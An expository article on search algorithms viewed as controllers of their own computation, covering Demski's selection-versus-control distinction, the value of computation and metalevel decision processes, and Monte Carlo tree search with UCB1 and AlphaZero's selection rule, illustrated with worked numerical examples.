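# Search algorithms as controllers of their own computation

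## Search, control and the choice of what to compute next

A search algorithm generates candidates, evaluates them and returns one. Chess programs search among moves, route planners among roads, and programs that train neural networks among settings of the weights. A controller is a rule that chooses each action based on the observations so far, to bring about some result. Thermostats, autopilots and cruise controls are examples.

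Search and control are connected because computing takes time. An algorithm that cannot examine every candidate must repeatedly decide what to examine next and when to stop. If it bases these decisions on the results it already has, it behaves much like a controller, with computations in place of furnace settings. How much of search this description captures is disputed.

### Three moves and thirty simulated games

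Suppose a program must choose among three moves, A, B and C, in a board game. It cannot work out every continuation, so it samples some of them. To test move A, it plays A on an internal copy of the board, finishes the game with random moves for both sides, and records a win or a loss. Then it chooses which of the three moves to test in the next simulated game. When time runs out, it plays the most promising move on the real board. The three moves are the candidates, the simulated games are the evaluations, and the move played on the real board is the output.

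Suppose a program has time for thirty simulated games and has used twenty. Move A has won 6 games out of 10, move B has won 4 out of 7, and move C has lost all 3. The program has not yet moved on the real board, so the three losses with C used some processing time but did not harm its position. It can still play C if later results favor it. The program followed some rule in simulating ten games with A and only three with C.

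### Thermostats and feedback

The first example in Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* is a household furnace with a thermostat. A sensor measures the temperature of the room. The controller compares this with the set point, the temperature the householder has chosen, and acts on the difference, which engineers call the error. The actuator, the device that can change the measured quantity, is a gas furnace.

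In the chapter's example, it is 50°F outside and the thermostat is set to 55°F. At 6 a.m. the setting rises to 65°F. The room is now too cold, so the gas valve opens and the furnace burns until the room is slightly above 65°F. The valve then closes, heat leaks out through the walls and roof, and the furnace lights again once the room is slightly below 65°F. The temperature keeps hovering around the set point, although the thermostat has no information about the weather or the insulation.

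Feedback, in which the observed results of earlier actions influence the next action, makes this possible. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, defines feedback more broadly, as any situation in which two changing systems influence each other.

Cruise control shows how much feedback can improve control. In the Pearson chapter's simplified car, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, so a controller with no speedometer can set the throttle at 6.5 degrees and get 65 mph on the flat. On a 1% uphill grade, the car slows to 60 mph and stays there, because under this open-loop control the throttle setting does not depend on the actual speed. If the controller instead reads the speedometer and opens the throttle ten degrees for every 1 mph of shortfall, the car settles at about 64.4 mph on the flat, since some shortfall has to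 remain to keep the throttle open. On the same hill, it loses only another 0.05 mph.

A thermostat corrects the actual temperature of a house as it changes, without comparing possible outcomes and choosing the better one.

### Demski's distinction between selection and control

Abram Demski (2019) distinguished two kinds of process in *Selection vs Control*. Demski was responding to an essay on machine learning that reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally through options and score them against an explicit objective. That definition excludes a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, a thermostat, and a plant growing toward the light. Demski thought it left out some powerful things.

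His example of selection is simulated annealing. The algorithm starts from some candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, changes it slightly at random and scores the result. It keeps improvements. Early in the run it also accepts some changes for the worse, which helps it escape from mediocre answers, and it accepts fewer of these as the run goes on. Several features make this selection in Demski's sense:

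- The algorithm can construct any candidate in the space directly.
- It gets a score for each one, though scoring may be expensive.
- How good a candidate is does not depend on which candidates came before it.
- Only the final output matters, so ten thousand terrible sets of weights along the way cost nothing but time.

His example of control is a heat-seeking missile. Its sensors detect the target's heat and its actuators steer it, but it flies only one path. It cannot try a path, see the result and start again. Each correction affects both the outcome and which corrections remain possible. Partial feedback during the flight is often enough to guide the missile well, but it gets full feedback only at the end, and only for the path it took.

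This difference complicates measuring how well a process has done. Demski starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to measure optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. For the program with three moves, the space is explicit, so we can compare the chosen move with one drawn at random. For the missile, the space consists of flights that never took place. Someone has to decide which of these flights to include and what an unguided missile would have done, and Demski sees no single correct way to decide.

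Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program must play well on every turn of a real game and cannot take moves back, so its play as a whole is control. Within each turn it tries out many moves on an internal board, which is selection. Demski regards putting a search inside a controller as the best way known to build a powerful controller. The search chooses moves by their simulated results, but the program's success depends on how they fare against the real opponent. A move may win most of its simulated games against random replies and still lose to a competent opponent, because the search is only as good as its model of the game.

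Demski presents the two as clusters of examples, and none of the sharper definitions he tries out in the essay fully satisfies him.

### The controller inside the search

Control can also be nested inside search. Demski observes that a good search algorithm is good at choosing which candidate to evaluate next given the results so far. This skill belongs on the control side of his distinction between search and control. Every choice matters because each evaluation uses processing power, and the algorithm can't backtrack to recover it. Whatever the underlying search is looking for, the job of this "search-controller" is, in his words, to "find that target, quickly".

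After twenty simulated games, the program has ten left. It can return to any of the three moves repeatedly, so it is free to select among them, but it cannot undo a simulated game. If it uses the twenty-first game on C and learns nothing useful, it still has only nine left. The program therefore follows a single path in using up its games, as the missile does.

Some algorithms use elaborate methods to choose what to evaluate next. Estimation-of-distribution algorithms, for example, build a statistical model of where good candidates lie and use it to generate the next ones. Demski adds that a search-controller could plan its next evaluation by running its own search, so the controller inside one selection process would contain another.

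### Object level and meta level

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, use a game-playing program much like the one above to explain the terms used in research on this kind of choice. The object-level decision is which action to take in the real world, in this case whether to play A, B or C. The meta-level decision is which computation to do next, or whether to stop computing and act. Hay and colleagues note that classical game programs mostly explored in a fixed order to a fixed depth, and so wasted effort on lines that were unpromising or entirely predictable.

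A program that simulates A, B and C in strict rotation, ten games each, and then picks the winner is searching, but its schedule doesn't depend on the results. At the meta level it therefore runs open-loop, like the car without a speedometer. It uses feedback, as the thermostat does, when the wins and losses so far influence which of the three it simulates next.

The standard mathematical description of repeated choice under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) points out that control engineers use the same set-up but call the decision-maker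 the controller and the environment the "plant", and use costs instead of rewards. In this broad sense, anything that follows a policy is a controller, whether or not it has a set point.

The object-level state might be the position on the board, which stays the same while the program computes. The meta-level state is the belief state, which changes with each computation and summarizes the results so far as probabilities over the values of the options. Hay and colleagues use a simple model in which, before any simulation, every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for each move. After *s* wins in *n* simulated games, a move's estimated win rate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The program needs to keep only the tally of wins and losses for each move, because the order of the results makes no difference.

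| Move | Simulated games | Wins | Estimated win rate | Estimate after one more win | Estimate after one more loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

If the program had to move now, it would play A. A win in a twenty-first game on B would change that by raising B to 0.60, above A. A loss in the next game on A would also change it, by lowering A to 0.54, below B. A single game on C cannot change the decision, because C would need five straight wins to take the lead, which have a 1 in 126 chance in this model. The belief state therefore contains the information a rule needs to identify where the next game might improve the decision.

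A metalevel policy is a rule that takes in the belief state and returns either a computation or the instruction to stop computing and play a move. *Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the term "metalevel Markov decision process" for a model of reasoning itself, rather than of the outside world and physical actions on it, as in an ordinary decision process.

### Is search only feedback control?

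Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, applies the description of search as control to every finite procedure whose internal steps matter only through the final output and the resources they use. Simulated annealing qualifies because only its final output matters. It is therefore selection by Demski's test and, one level up, a policy for choosing computations. But because the description fits every such procedure, the fit alone cannot show that search is nothing more than control. Tuisov uses the fit only to mark where the framework applies and does not present it as a result.

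The two opening examples also differ in ways that their shared vocabulary obscures. The furnace warms a real house, whereas the twenty-first simulated game changes only the program's record of A, B and C, not their strength. Murphy makes the same point about optimizing an unknown function, where each query changes the agent's beliefs but not the function. The thermostat also has a set point, 65°F, so it can measure how far off the temperature is at any moment. The program has no such figure to compare against because it isn't given the best move's win rate.

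Explicit search builds candidates and compares them, and there are three views on whether this is only feedback control steering toward good candidates. The first is that search is control. On this view, a search works because it uses the results of earlier computations to choose each new one, and comparing candidates is how this controller takes its measurements. The second is that search differs from control, because a process that can construct options, score them and throw most of them away has an ability that no thermostat or missile has, however well a controller manages its time. The third, which Demski leans toward at the end of his essay, is that selection and control are two descriptions of one process, and which one to use depends on what one wants to know.

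## Search as a series of decisions about what to compute

Decision theory gives the view that search is control an exact mathematical form. In 1968 J. E. Matheson observed that choosing a computation is a decision under uncertainty, so the usual methods for such decisions apply. Matheson drew on the theory of information value, which measures the benefit of learning something before acting. In the same year the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search in this way.

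Good also coined the term "Type II rationality" for behavior that takes into account the resources reasoning uses. Type I rationality means following the axioms of decision theory regardless of those resources. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces both terms to a 1952 paper by Good. Between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built working programs based on these ideas for single-player problems and the board game Othello. In 2012, Hay and colleagues put the theory into general form and proved its main theorems.

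### The value of one more computation

The central quantity is the value of computation, which is how much a computation is expected to improve the final choice, minus a penalty for the resources it uses. In the earlier example, the program with three moves would play A if it stopped after twenty simulated games.

B has a 5/9 chance of winning one more game, in which case the program would switch to B and gain 0.0167. If B lost, the program would stay with A and gain nothing, so the expected improvement is 5/9 × 0.0167, or about 0.0093. Another game with A would change the program's choice only if A lost, which has a 5/12 chance. Switching to B would then gain 0.0171, so the expected improvement is about 0.0071. The expected improvement from another game with C is zero, because no single game can bring C into the lead.

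The next game should therefore go to B, if another game is worth simulating at all. That depends on the value of the time it takes, which must be measured in the same units as the benefit. Suppose the time for one game is worth 0.01, or one percentage point of the program's chance of winning. Then, if only one more game were possible, the program should stop and play A.

Horvitz and colleagues considered a case in which delay can clearly cause harm. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. The advice depends on the probability that she is in respiratory failure, which the program calculates from a large network of linked medical facts. If she is in failure and treatment comes late, her heart may stop. If she is not, putting her on a ventilator needlessly risks a long hospital stay and pneumonia. In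 the worst case, the calculation time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The program can treat its own eventual answer as an unknown quantity. In an invented example, untreated failure is worth 0, a patient who is not in failure and stays off the ventilator is worth 100, and any patient on a ventilator is worth 70. The ventilator is then the better choice whenever the probability of failure exceeds 0.3. After a few milliseconds, the program expects the full calculation to put that probability at either 0.1 or 0.7, with equal chances. Its current estimate is the average, 0.4, so if it had to act at once it would recommend the ventilator, for a value of 70. If it could finish the calculation instantly, half the time it would get 0.1 and keep the patient off the ventilator, for an expected value of 90, and half the time it would get 0.7 and recommend the ventilator, for 70. The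 average is 80, which is 10 more than the value of acting on the current estimate. Horvitz and colleagues call this difference the expected value of perfect computation. No partial calculation can be worth more, and the program should keep calculating only while the expected gain exceeds the harm from waiting.

Researchers now use the same quantity to train language models. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a method by De Sabbata and colleagues that rewards a model for written reasoning. The reward is how much the reasoning increases the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, minus a penalty for each token (word or word fragment) in the reasoning. Models trained this way write short reasoning for easy problems and longer reasoning for hard ones.

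### A decision process made of computations

One computation rarely settles a choice, so the theory has to value whole sequences of them. Hay and colleagues do this with a metalevel Markov decision process. They begin with a probability model that covers both the unknown values of the options and the results of every computation the program could perform. The process then has these parts:

- **States:** the belief states, plus a final state for having stopped.
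- **Actions:** the available computations, and stopping.
- **Transition probabilities:** the model's probability for each result of a computation, given the results so far. For another game with B they are 5/9 for a win and 4/9 for a loss.
- **Rewards:** −*c* for each computation and, on stopping, the estimated value of the option that looks best at that point.

Write *m*(*b*) for the highest estimated value among the options in belief state *b*. Suppose a policy performs *N* computations and stops in belief state *B*. It has then collected −*c* a total of *N* times, followed by *m*(*B*) once, which adds up to *m*(*B*) − *cN*. Both *B* and *N* depend on how the computations turn out, so the value of following the policy from *b* is an average over the possible results:

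*V*(*b*) = E[*m*(*B*) − *cN*]

The optimal policy makes this as large as possible from every belief state. At each point it compares two figures. One is *m*(*b*), the reward for stopping now. The other is the most it can expect if it pays *c*, observes one more result and continues optimally from there:

*V*\*(*b*) = max { *m*(*b*), max over computations of (−*c* + E[*V*\*(next belief state)]) }

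The constant penalty per computation is a simplification. A program with a deadline also fits the model if its state includes the time it has used.

The controller's only gain is *m*(*B*), the result of comparing the candidates at the end. A computation is therefore worth doing only if it could change which candidate wins, either by itself or together with later computations. The theory turns search into a control problem, but the reward is still defined by comparing candidates.

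### One known option and one unknown

The smallest interesting case has two options. One has a known success rate of 1/2. The other has an unknown success rate, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the program can simulate it with a penalty of *c* per trial. Before any simulation, both options have an expected success rate of 1/2.

A first simulation succeeds with probability 1/2. Success raises the estimate for the unknown option to 2/3, and the program would choose it. Failure lowers the estimate to 1/3, and the program would choose the known option, which is still worth 1/2. The average of 2/3 and 1/2 is 7/12, so the simulation is worth 7/12 − 1/2 = 1/12 before accounting for the computation it uses.

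Later simulations are worth less because each one moves the estimate less. A single result is most useful when the two options look equally good. If they look equally good after *n* simulations, a success raises the unknown option's estimate by 1/(2(*n* + 3)), and the chance of a success is 1/2, so the next simulation is worth 1/(4(*n* + 3)). This equals the 1/12 above when *n* = 0 and falls to exactly 0.01 when *n* = 22.

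At *c* = 0.01, then, once the program has done 22 simulations, the expected gain from one more is at most *c*, whatever the results were. A longer run isn't worthwhile either, because its total expected gain is the sum of the expected gains of its steps, and none of these exceeds *c*. The optimal policy therefore runs at most 22 simulations. If the known option is worth *λ* instead of 1/2, Hay and colleagues prove a limit of *λ*(1 − *λ*)/*c* − 3.

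Because of this limit, the program can calculate the optimal policy by starting from the belief states with 22 simulations, where stopping is certainly right, and working backward to the beginning. At *c* = 0.01, the optimal policy never runs more than five simulations, runs 2.8 on average, and has a value of 0.577 after costs.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

Working backward through every belief state is practical with two options, but much less so with twenty-five. A myopic policy avoids this work by valuing each computation as if it were the last one allowed, as in the sums for A, B and C above. Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy continues computing whenever the myopic one does. However, the myopic policy may stop too early, since changing a choice often takes more than one result.

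In the two-option case, the policy runs exactly one simulation, however small *c* is. If that simulation fails, the estimate falls to 1/3. One success would only bring it back to 1/2, level with the known option, and a tie gains nothing, so the policy stops. It also stops after a first success, because one failure would only lower the estimate to 1/2. But after a first failure, two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/5, a gain of 1/10 over the known option. Their probability is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so trying for them is worth 1/60, or 0.0167. The policy would need the second of these simulations only if the first succeeded, so it would run 4/3 on average. At *c* = 0.01 per simulation, that deducts 0.0133, which is less than the expected gain, so the policy should continue.

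After two failures the estimate is 1/4, and a success raises it only to 2/5. No single simulation can change the choice, so the myopic policy again values each one at zero before cost. Stopping there happens to be correct at *c* = 0.01 but is a mistake at *c* = 0.001. There is a 1/20 chance of three successes in a row, which would raise the estimate to 4/7. Trying for them is worth 1/280, or about 0.0036, and costs 0.00135 on average.

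As the penalty for each simulation shrinks, the value of the optimal policy approaches 5/8, the value of choosing with the unknown success rate known. The myopic policy stays at 7/12 and gives up a third of the possible gain. Hay and colleagues found the same plateau in an experiment with 25 options of unknown success rate, over 1,000 trials. The myopic policy soon stopped benefiting from a smaller penalty because it reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

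The weakness also appears in robot planning. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026), in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, simulated a robot crossing a radioactive area, where time spent planning adds to its exposure. The robot should plan where radiation is low and cross the dangerous zones without pausing. A myopic controller can account for the exposure from planning at the robot's current position, but not for the lower exposure from planning a few steps further on.

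Budd and colleagues compared the myopic controller with one that had learned from 10,000 practice problems when to plan and when to move. They measured each controller's excess cost over the best possible route with free planning, and the myopic controller's excess was 2.4 times as large as the learned controller's. The learned controller could also adjust the planner's settings, but it did almost as well without that ability. In their other test, on a racetrack where an obstacle might block the nearer finish line, the myopic controller's average excess was only 37% larger, and the adjustable settings accounted for a good part of that difference.

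### Looking far ahead at one option

Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy. It looks any number of computations ahead but assumes they will all examine the same option. The policy applies only when each computation bears on a single option, as a simulated game with B does.

Under the blinkered policy, the program calculates for each option what it would gain by examining that option alone for as long as this is worthwhile, with the best of the others as a fixed alternative. Each calculation is a problem with one known and one unknown option, which the program can solve by working backward. It solves one such problem per option, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of options. The value that the policy gives to a computation is never lower than the myopic value and never higher than the true optimal value.

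Move C shows the difference. Its myopic value is zero before cost, but it has a 1 in 126 chance of winning the five straight games it needs, which would put it 0.0167 ahead of A. That possibility is worth about 0.0001. This is too little to justify giving C the next game at any realistic cost, but a game could be justified if games cost less and C had a better record. In the experiment with 25 options, the blinkered policy lost less than every other policy in the comparison, including one from the theory of bandit problems, where choices are repeated and every payoff counts.

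It can still go wrong, because it never plans to examine one option and then use the result to decide whether to examine another. Hay and colleagues also show that no method that scores each option only by that option's own record can be optimal in general. In their example, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75. The third has a known value, and learning the value of either unknown option reduces the final payoff by 0.2.

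| Value of the known option | Stop now | Examine the first option | Examine the second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The figures are expected values after costs, assuming optimal choices from then on. When the known option is worth 0, the program would choose the second option by default, and its best chance of improving on that is to find that the first is worth 1.5. When the known option is worth 1, a bad result for the second option matters less because the program can fall back on the known one, so the second becomes the better one to examine. The order reverses although nothing about the two unknown options has changed. A good search controller therefore has to compare the candidates with one another even to decide which to examine.

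### How long an optimal search can last

The expected number of computations in an optimal search is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost per computation. The value of perfect information is what the program would gain if it learned everything relevant without computing. The limit holds because the program can always stop at once, so the optimal policy's expected computation cost cannot exceed its expected gain, which in turn cannot exceed the value of perfect information. In the example with a uniform prior, perfect knowledge of the success rate is worth 5/8 − 1/2 = 1/8, so at *c* = 0.01 the optimal policy makes at most 12.5 simulations on average.

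A rational agent's computation can end up costing more than the decision could be worth. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the known option again succeeds half the time, but the unknown one has a success rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal chances. Each success doubles the odds in favor of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between the numbers of successes and failures matters. If each simulation costs 0.005, for example, the optimal policy continues until one number is ahead of the other by two. Successes and failures can alternate for any number of simulations before that happens, so the total cost has no upper limit.

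A program that starts level has a 4/9 probability of being level again after two simulations (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, but the arithmetic gives 4/9). Its belief state is then the same as at the start, so if the first simulation was worth its cost, the next one is too, however many the program has already run. On average it makes 3.6 simulations. In about one run in 660, it is still level after sixteen simulations and makes at least two more, which brings the total cost to at least 0.09, more than the 0.083 that perfect information was worth at the start. No fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough, although the search eventually ends with probability one.

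### Choosing which node to expand

Many searches build a tree rather than sample whole games. The root is the current position, each branch is a possible action, and each node is the position that action leads to. The program expands a node by generating the positions one step further on and scoring them with a rough evaluation formula. In a two-player game, it carries the scores back to the root by assuming that it will choose the highest-valued branch on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest-valued one. The standard alpha-beta method searches to a fixed depth and skips branches that provably cannot affect the result.

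Russell and Wefald treated each expansion as a computation with a value. Their program repeatedly makes the expansion with the highest expected benefit minus cost, and plays its best move when no expansion has a positive net value. Let *α* be the value of the move that now looks best. Expanding a node under a rival move helps only if it raises that rival above *α*, so the expected benefit is

∫ (*x* − *α*) *p*(*x*) d*x*, for *x* from *α* upward,

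where *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the rival's value after the expansion. Suppose the best move is worth 10, and an expansion has a 1/4 chance of raising a rival from 8 to 14 and otherwise leaves it below 10. The benefit is then 1/4 × 4 = 1. The reasoning is the same as for the twenty-first game with B.

For many nodes the benefit is exactly zero, because a change deep in the tree affects the root only if it changes the value of every node in between. If a line of play begins with a reply that the opponent would not choose, raising its value leaves the value of the move above it unchanged. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, first presented in 1990, Russell (2013) turned this and similar observations into quick tests for nodes that a program can ignore. Russell also valued each new position separately, so a program can stop expanding a node halfway, once it has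 a good enough estimate.

Russell tested the method in Othello against alpha-beta, using the same evaluation formula for both. Russell's program tied 8–8 with alpha-beta searching to depth 2, expanding 9,280 nodes to alpha-beta's 44,866. It won 6–2 against alpha-beta searching to depth 6, with 76,371 nodes to 4,640,323, about one-sixtieth as many. Eight games are too few to establish which program is stronger, and Russell had set the penalty for time so that the new program would at least match its opponent. The node counts are more informative. Both programs scored positions in the same way, so the reduction must come from how the new one chose which nodes to expand and when to stop. But node counts don't measure running time, because they leave out the time spent working out the benefit of each expansion.

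The earlier program, described in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989), also beat alpha-beta soundly while expanding significantly fewer nodes. The same paper shows that the assumption behind the myopic policy does not hold in general. Evidently, a myopic rule can stop too early in principle and still perform much better than a fixed schedule.

Searches with no opponent, such as route finding and sliding-tile puzzles, often use A\*, which always expands the node with the lowest sum of the cost so far and the estimated cost to the goal. A\* is essentially the fastest way to find a solution and prove that it has the lowest cost, but for many problems the proof takes too long. The theory of Hay and colleagues does not provide an alternative, because it covers only the choice among options at the root. Deeper in the tree, computations are used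 to improve a node's estimate, not to choose an action there.

*A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (Klimenko, Kurniawati and Gallagher, 2018; first version 2015) extended the theory to the whole tree. In its "abstract search" decision process, the state is the partly built tree, and each action adds one branch. The tree records only certain features of each node, such as its estimated distance from the goal. The transition probabilities are the chances that a new node will have each possible set of features, given its parent's features. After every step, the search has a constant chance of being halted by someone. The reward at each step is minus the cost of the best solution so far, so good solutions count for more if they are found early. In this framework, the best possible search algorithm is the optimal policy of the process.

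There are far too many possible trees to calculate that policy exactly, so Klimenko and colleagues approximate it by ranking each branch by its expected reduction in cost divided by the expected number of steps spent on it. One of their examples shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose one node has ten branches of 20 steps, each with an even chance of leading to a solution, and another has a single branch of 5 steps with a 90% chance. The second node is better because it probably leads to a lower-cost solution, and sooner. Some earlier algorithms would choose the first because it is more likely to contain a solution, at 99.9%.

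In tests on random trees, the new algorithm had the lowest average cost over time in the four hardest of six settings and was narrowly behind one other algorithm in the two easiest. In the hardest setting, its cost was 28% above that of an ideal search that starts with a solution of optimal average cost, while the four other algorithms were 33% to 57% above it. The trees were all artificial, and the new algorithm was given the exact probabilities used to generate them, which no one has for a real routing problem.

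### How a reasoner can learn anything by computing

All of these calculations treat the result of a computation as uncertain, which standard probability theory does not permit. For example, someone who has not worked out whether 8,633 is prime might reasonably give it even odds. But it follows from the rules of arithmetic alone that 8,633 is 89 × 97. The axioms of probability assign 1 to whatever is logically certain and 0 to whatever is logically impossible, so a reasoner who obeys them must give a probability of 0 that 8,633 is prime, even before doing any arithmetic. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

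Such a reasoner gains nothing by computing. In chess, the rules and the position together determine the value of every move, so under the axioms a program that has both already has all the information a search could produce. Each computation would leave its probabilities unchanged and so have no value, even if it took no time. The optimal policy would be to stop immediately and play the perfect move. The result of an expansion follows from what the program already holds in memory, whereas the thermostat's temperature reading brings in information about the house that the controller could not have derived.

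Good's answer was to allow probabilities that change through thinking, without new evidence, which Good later called dynamic probabilities. It is then legitimate to give 8,633 even odds now and revise them after a few trial divisions. Similarly, the program for the patient on the ventilator has one probability distribution over the answer its calculation will eventually give, and another over the probabilities it will assign after a little more time.

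Hay and colleagues build the same idea into their definitions. They represent the result of each computation as a random variable correlated with the unknown values of the options, so the ordinary mathematics of experiments applies. This description is more natural for a simulated game with random moves, which is much like drawing a sample, than for expanding a node, which gives the same result every time. To get a probability distribution for the results of expanding nodes, Russell used statistics on earlier Othello positions. The method treats each node as a random member of a population of similar nodes.

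Klimenko and colleagues explain why this can be consistent. A search algorithm uses only some of the information in each position. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it may use only the total distance of the tiles from where they belong. Many different puzzles have the same total, so an algorithm that uses only this total is uncertain about which puzzle it is solving, and expanding a node gives it new information in the ordinary sense. This turns uncertainty about logic into uncertainty about the problem, which probability theory can handle.

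"Optimal" now means optimal only for a program that ignores part of what it has in memory. A program that used more features of the same position could do better, and the theory does not determine which features to use. The program also needs the probabilities as input, and if the Othello statistics came from games unlike the present one, it would expand the wrong nodes even while following the theory exactly. Klimenko and colleagues also have to assume that, once the features of a node are known, nothing elsewhere in the tree gives further information about what lies below it. This assumption fails when two routes lead to the same place, as they do on any road map.

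Klimenko and colleagues object that the estimates in Decision-Theoretic A\*, Russell and Wefald's method for problems without an opponent, cannot obey the axioms of probability and utility, and that the method therefore lacks a solid theoretical basis. Even versions with consistent estimates assume that the program knows every consequence of its simplified model, including the value of each possible computation, although working out these values also takes computation.

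## Monte Carlo tree search as allocation of trials

Working out the value of every possible computation takes a probability model and a lot of extra calculation. Monte Carlo tree search, the search method used by the Go program AlphaGo, avoids most of this work. At each position, it treats the available moves like slot machines with unknown payoffs and uses a short formula to choose which move to try next.

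### Growing a tree from simulated games

The program that chose among A, B and C played at random after the first move, so it learned only how well each move does against random replies. Monte Carlo tree search also keeps records for later positions and uses them to make the simulated play stronger. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting at the root, the program moves down the tree, applying a selection rule at each node, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
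2. It adds that position as a new node.
3. It plays on from there to the end of the game, usually with random moves.
4. It goes back along the path and updates the number of trials and the average result of every move on it.

Suppose the opponent has two replies to move A, and the program wins 80% of simulated games after one and 20% after the other. If the replies are random, the program wins half the games that follow A. Once the tree contains both replies, the selection rule chooses for the opponent at that node. It tries the stronger reply, the one that leaves the program winning 20%, more and more often, so A's average falls toward 20%. When time runs out, the program plays the root move with the highest average or, in some versions, the most trials.

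*Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* (2026) reduces the method to a loop: sample a game, record the result, update the estimates, and sample differently next time. The selection rule in the first step greatly affects the loop's efficiency.

### A bandit problem at every node

In a bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or "arms", and keeps all the winnings. The cumulative regret is the amount by which these winnings fall short, on average, of what the best arm would have paid if played every time. For a large class of payoff distributions, no strategy can make cumulative regret grow more slowly than the logarithm of the number of trials. The UCB1 rule, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer analyzed in 2002, stays within a constant factor of that limit. After *t* trials in total, it plays the arm with the highest score

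*x̄* + √(2 ln *t* / *s*),

where *x̄* is the arm's average payoff so far and *s* is the number of times the gambler has played it. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for arms with fewer trials.

Suppose one arm has averaged 0.6 over 50 trials and another 0.5 over 10. With *t* = 60, the bonuses are about 0.40 and 0.90, so the scores are about 1.00 and 1.40, and UCB1 plays the second arm. If that arm's average stayed at 0.5, UCB1 would play it 23 times in a row before the first arm's score became higher.

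UCB1 gets its name from the score, which is an upper confidence bound. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and an arm's trials are independent, the chance that its true average exceeds its score is at most 1/*t*⁴, or about one in 13 million after 60 total trials. An arm's bonus grows slowly with *t* while the arm goes untried, so UCB1 eventually tries every arm again.

In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* proposed treating every node of a search tree as a separate bandit problem. The arms are the moves available at that node, and the payoffs are the results of the simulations that pass through it. They called the method UCT, for "UCB applied to trees". They were motivated by the fact that the benefit of ignoring moves multiplies with depth. A program that could ignore half the moves at each of twenty levels would have about one-millionth as much to examine.

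The payoffs of a move in a tree change over time, unlike those of an ordinary arm, because the play further down changes as the search continues. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with a suitably enlarged bonus, the chance of recommending the wrong move at the root still falls to zero as a power of the number of simulations. They also tested UCT on artificial games with random payoffs, averaging over 200 game trees with 200 runs on each. UCT found the correct move after examining about as many final positions as alpha-beta, and sometimes fewer if a small error rate was acceptable. Sampling all moves evenly left a significant error rate.

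UCB1 and the value of computation can rank the same options differently. After the twenty simulated games with A, B and C, the UCB1 scores are 1.37, 1.50 and 1.41. Both methods choose B for the next game, but UCB1 ranks C second because C has had only three trials, while the value of computation ranks it last because no single game with C could change the program's choice.

### The prior in AlphaZero

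UCT has to try every move at a node once before it can compare them, which is expensive in Go, where a full-size board allows up to 362 moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, avoids this with a neural network. The network gives each move *a* a prior probability *π*(*a*) of being the right one, and it estimates the value of a new position without a random game to the end. At each node, AlphaZero then selects the move with the highest

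*Q*(*a*) + *c* *π*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)),

where *Q*(*a*) is the move's estimated value, *n*(*a*) is its number of visits (trials), *N* is the total for all moves at the node, and *c* is a constant.

If the two arms above are moves with estimated values of 0.6 and 0.5 after 50 and 10 visits, and *c* is 1, equal priors give scores of 0.68 and 0.85, so AlphaZero tries the second move. If the network instead assigns priors of 0.8 and 0.2, the scores are 0.72 and 0.64, and AlphaZero tries the first.

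### Visit counts as an improved policy

DeepMind's researchers had handcrafted this formula, loosely inspired by bandit theory. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that it approximately solves a problem from another part of machine learning. A program must give each move a probability *y*(*a*), with a high expected value but without straying too far from the prior. It maximizes

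Σ *q*(*a*) *y*(*a*) − *λ* KL(*π*, *y*),

where *q*(*a*) is the move's estimated value and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*π*, *y*) measures how much *y* differs from the prior. The penalty for differing is called a regularizer. Its weight, *λ* = *c*√*N*/(*k* + *N*) for *k* moves, shrinks as the search continues, so the results gradually outweigh the prior. The solution gives each move the probability *λπ*(*a*)/(*α* − *q*(*a*)), with *α* set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

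In the example with equal priors, the solution is 0.68 for the first move and 0.32 for the second. Their actual shares of the visits are 0.82 and 0.18, counting one extra visit for each move as Grill and colleagues do. The second move's share is below the solution, and AlphaZero tries that move. With priors of 0.8 and 0.2, the solution is 0.88 and 0.12, so the first move's share is now too low and AlphaZero tries the first move instead.

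This agreement holds in general. Grill and colleagues prove that the formula always selects a move whose share of the visits is no higher than its probability in the solution. They also show that a version of UCT approximates a similar solution, with a different measure of distance from the prior. A rule that came from minimizing a gambler's losses can therefore also improve a rough policy.

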